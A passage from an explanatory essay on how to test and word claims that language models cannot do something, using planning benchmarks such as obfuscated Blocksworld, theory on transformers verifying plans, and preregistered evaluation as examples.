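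| Question | PlanBench to September 2024 | *Chain of Thoughtlessness* | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the prompts find the ability in a similar model known to have it? | Not tested | Not tested | Only in reasoning models |
| Did the testers set a budget for finding good prompts? | No | No | No |
| How varied were the methods? | About eight for GPT-4, two for most models | Several chain-of-thought prompts and majority voting | One prompt |
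| Did they tune prompts on separate problems? | No tuning reported | No tuning reported | No tuning reported, but the test tasks were new |
| Did models have room to work, and tools? | Mostly told to give only the actions; validator feedback for GPT-4 | Written steps, no tools | Room for reasoning models only, no tools |
| Did they try fine-tuning? | GPT-3 only | No | No |
| Did they separate spurious failures from real ones? | Partly: set blocked answers aside, but counted unreadable ones as wrong | Did not separate slips from a missing method | Partly: read one model's reasoning |

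The eighth question is whether another team has tried to do better, as other teams have for PlanBench. On the plain problems, DeepMind and Sel's team exposed shortcomings in the notation, the number of examples, and the help models got with checking plans and tracking blocks. Fine-tuning, which the Arizona group had tried only on GPT-3, also raised scores sharply. The failures on obfuscated problems have held up better, partly because fewer people have tried to overturn them.

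*Chain of Thoughtlessness* gave models more room to write than the other PlanBench work did, but its interpretation of the falling accuracy on taller stacks was weak. Sel's prompt taught much the same procedure and added regular reminders of where the blocks were. Its success suggests that many of the failures came from losing track of the blocks, although the two studies used different problems.

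Corrêa and colleagues mainly claim that the best models can plan, so they need less elicitation. A positive claim needs a reliable validator and new problems, and their study had both. The checklist matters for the failures they report, such as GPT-4.1's score of zero on the obfuscated tasks. None of the studies discussed here has tried to improve on that score with the same model.

None of the three studies added a margin for better prompts. For GPT-4 on plain Blocksworld, even a margin that doubled the score would have been too small. The model solved 34 per cent of problems in 2023 with one example, and Sel's team later reached 82 per cent.

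### What theory can add

If someone proved that a model can't do something, nobody would need to search through prompts to show it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that an inability argument could in theory rest on understanding the system instead of testing it.

Arithmetic proves that no model can list the moves for the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi in Apple's format within 64,000 tokens, however well it plans. *What Lies Beyond Perception* builds a theory on a similar idea, that a system must treat two inputs the same way if it can't tell them apart. If faulty software cuts the goal off the end of a planning prompt, two problems with conflicting goals look identical, and no single answer can solve both. Both proofs are about the conditions of the test and would apply equally to a perfect planner.

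A proof about the models themselves is harder to find. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, ask whether a transformer trained only on short plans can learn to check longer ones. The answer depends on how a domain's actions change the facts.

In what they call a well-formed domain, every effect of an action really changes something. An action that makes a fact true can happen only when the fact is false, and the reverse. A checker can then work out whether a fact holds by counting:

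value now = value at the start + times added − times deleted,

where 1 means true and 0 means false. In the three-block problem from the first section, A is not clear at the start because C sits on it. Unstacking C makes A clear, picking A up ends that, and stacking A on B makes it clear again. The count is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, so A is clear at the end. Transformers are good at this sort of counting, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that under idealised training they learn to check plans of any length in well-formed domains. They prove the same for domains in which actions only ever make facts true.

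Counting fails when an action can have no effect. Suppose one action puts a red ball in a bag and another removes all the red balls. After two additions and then one removal, additions minus removals is 1, but the bag has no red balls. The checker has to find the last action that mattered, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers do not reliably learn to do this for longer plans. The same is true of some domains where an action's effect depends on the current state, such as a switch that turns a light on if it was off and off if it was on.

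The experiments fit the theory. The researchers trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the well-formed domains but fell with length in the version of the ball domain that allows redundant actions. In a puzzle about switching off lights, the models did no better than chance when the effect of a press depended on which lights were on. When the researchers rewrote the puzzle with a separate action for every combination of lights, the models checked the longer plans perfectly. Even a proof of inability may therefore apply only to one way of writing the problem.

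Ordinary Blocksworld is well-formed because each of its four actions changes every fact listed as one of its effects, and renaming doesn't alter this. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that the transformer architecture prevents models from learning to check Blocksworld plans under either set of names. But the theory assumes that the model has trained on the domain, so it doesn't cover obfuscated Blocksworld, where the new action names first appear to the model in the prompt.

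The results are also limited to checking a plan, which is usually easier than finding one, and the models in the experiments gave a verdict with no written working. A reasoning model could write down the state after every action, so it would not need to count back through the whole plan. Testers can still use the theory to predict which domains will cause trouble. A failure predicted this way is better evidence of a real limit than one explained afterwards.

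### Wording a negative claim

A negative claim can be too broad in the models, tasks or methods it covers. The table lists wordings from the most overstated to the most accurate.

| Wording | How it stands |
|---|---|
| "Language models cannot plan." | False: Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 competition tasks |
| "GPT-4 cannot plan." | Too broad: it solved 82 per cent of plain Blocksworld problems with a better prompt |
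| "GPT-4 cannot solve obfuscated Blocksworld." | Gives no success rate: it solved 54 of 600 problems with the state-tracking prompt |
| "No prompt can get GPT-4 to solve half of the obfuscated problems." | Clear but unproven: testers left promising prompts untried |
| "GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 obfuscated problems with one example and one answer each." | True, but only about one prompt |

A fuller version would also say what the testers tried and what they left out:

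In tests published in 2023 and 2024, researchers at Arizona State University tried about eight methods on GPT-4. The model solved no more than about 10 per cent of obfuscated Blocksworld problems unless an outside validator helped. The researchers did not fine-tune it, show it more than one solved example, or give it a written procedure.

The claim must mention fine-tuning because Verma and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 59 of 100 obfuscated problems after they trained it, which would otherwise seem to contradict the claim. In its guide *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED similarly asks evaluators to report enough for readers to understand and trust a result.

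This wording describes past tests. Saying "cannot" also takes a prediction, with the kind of limit on effort discussed earlier:

> We expect that two engineers with a month and $1,000 could not get GPT-4 to solve half of a new set of obfuscated Blocksworld problems by prompting alone, with no outside validator or planner.

The existing studies give only moderate support for this prediction because nobody tried some of the possible prompts. A team could strengthen that support by publishing its methods and threshold, then spending that month and money itself. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. If another team then got GPT-4 to 60 per cent within the same limits, the prediction would be wrong. A success by a newer model, or by GPT-4 after fine-tuning, would not affect it.
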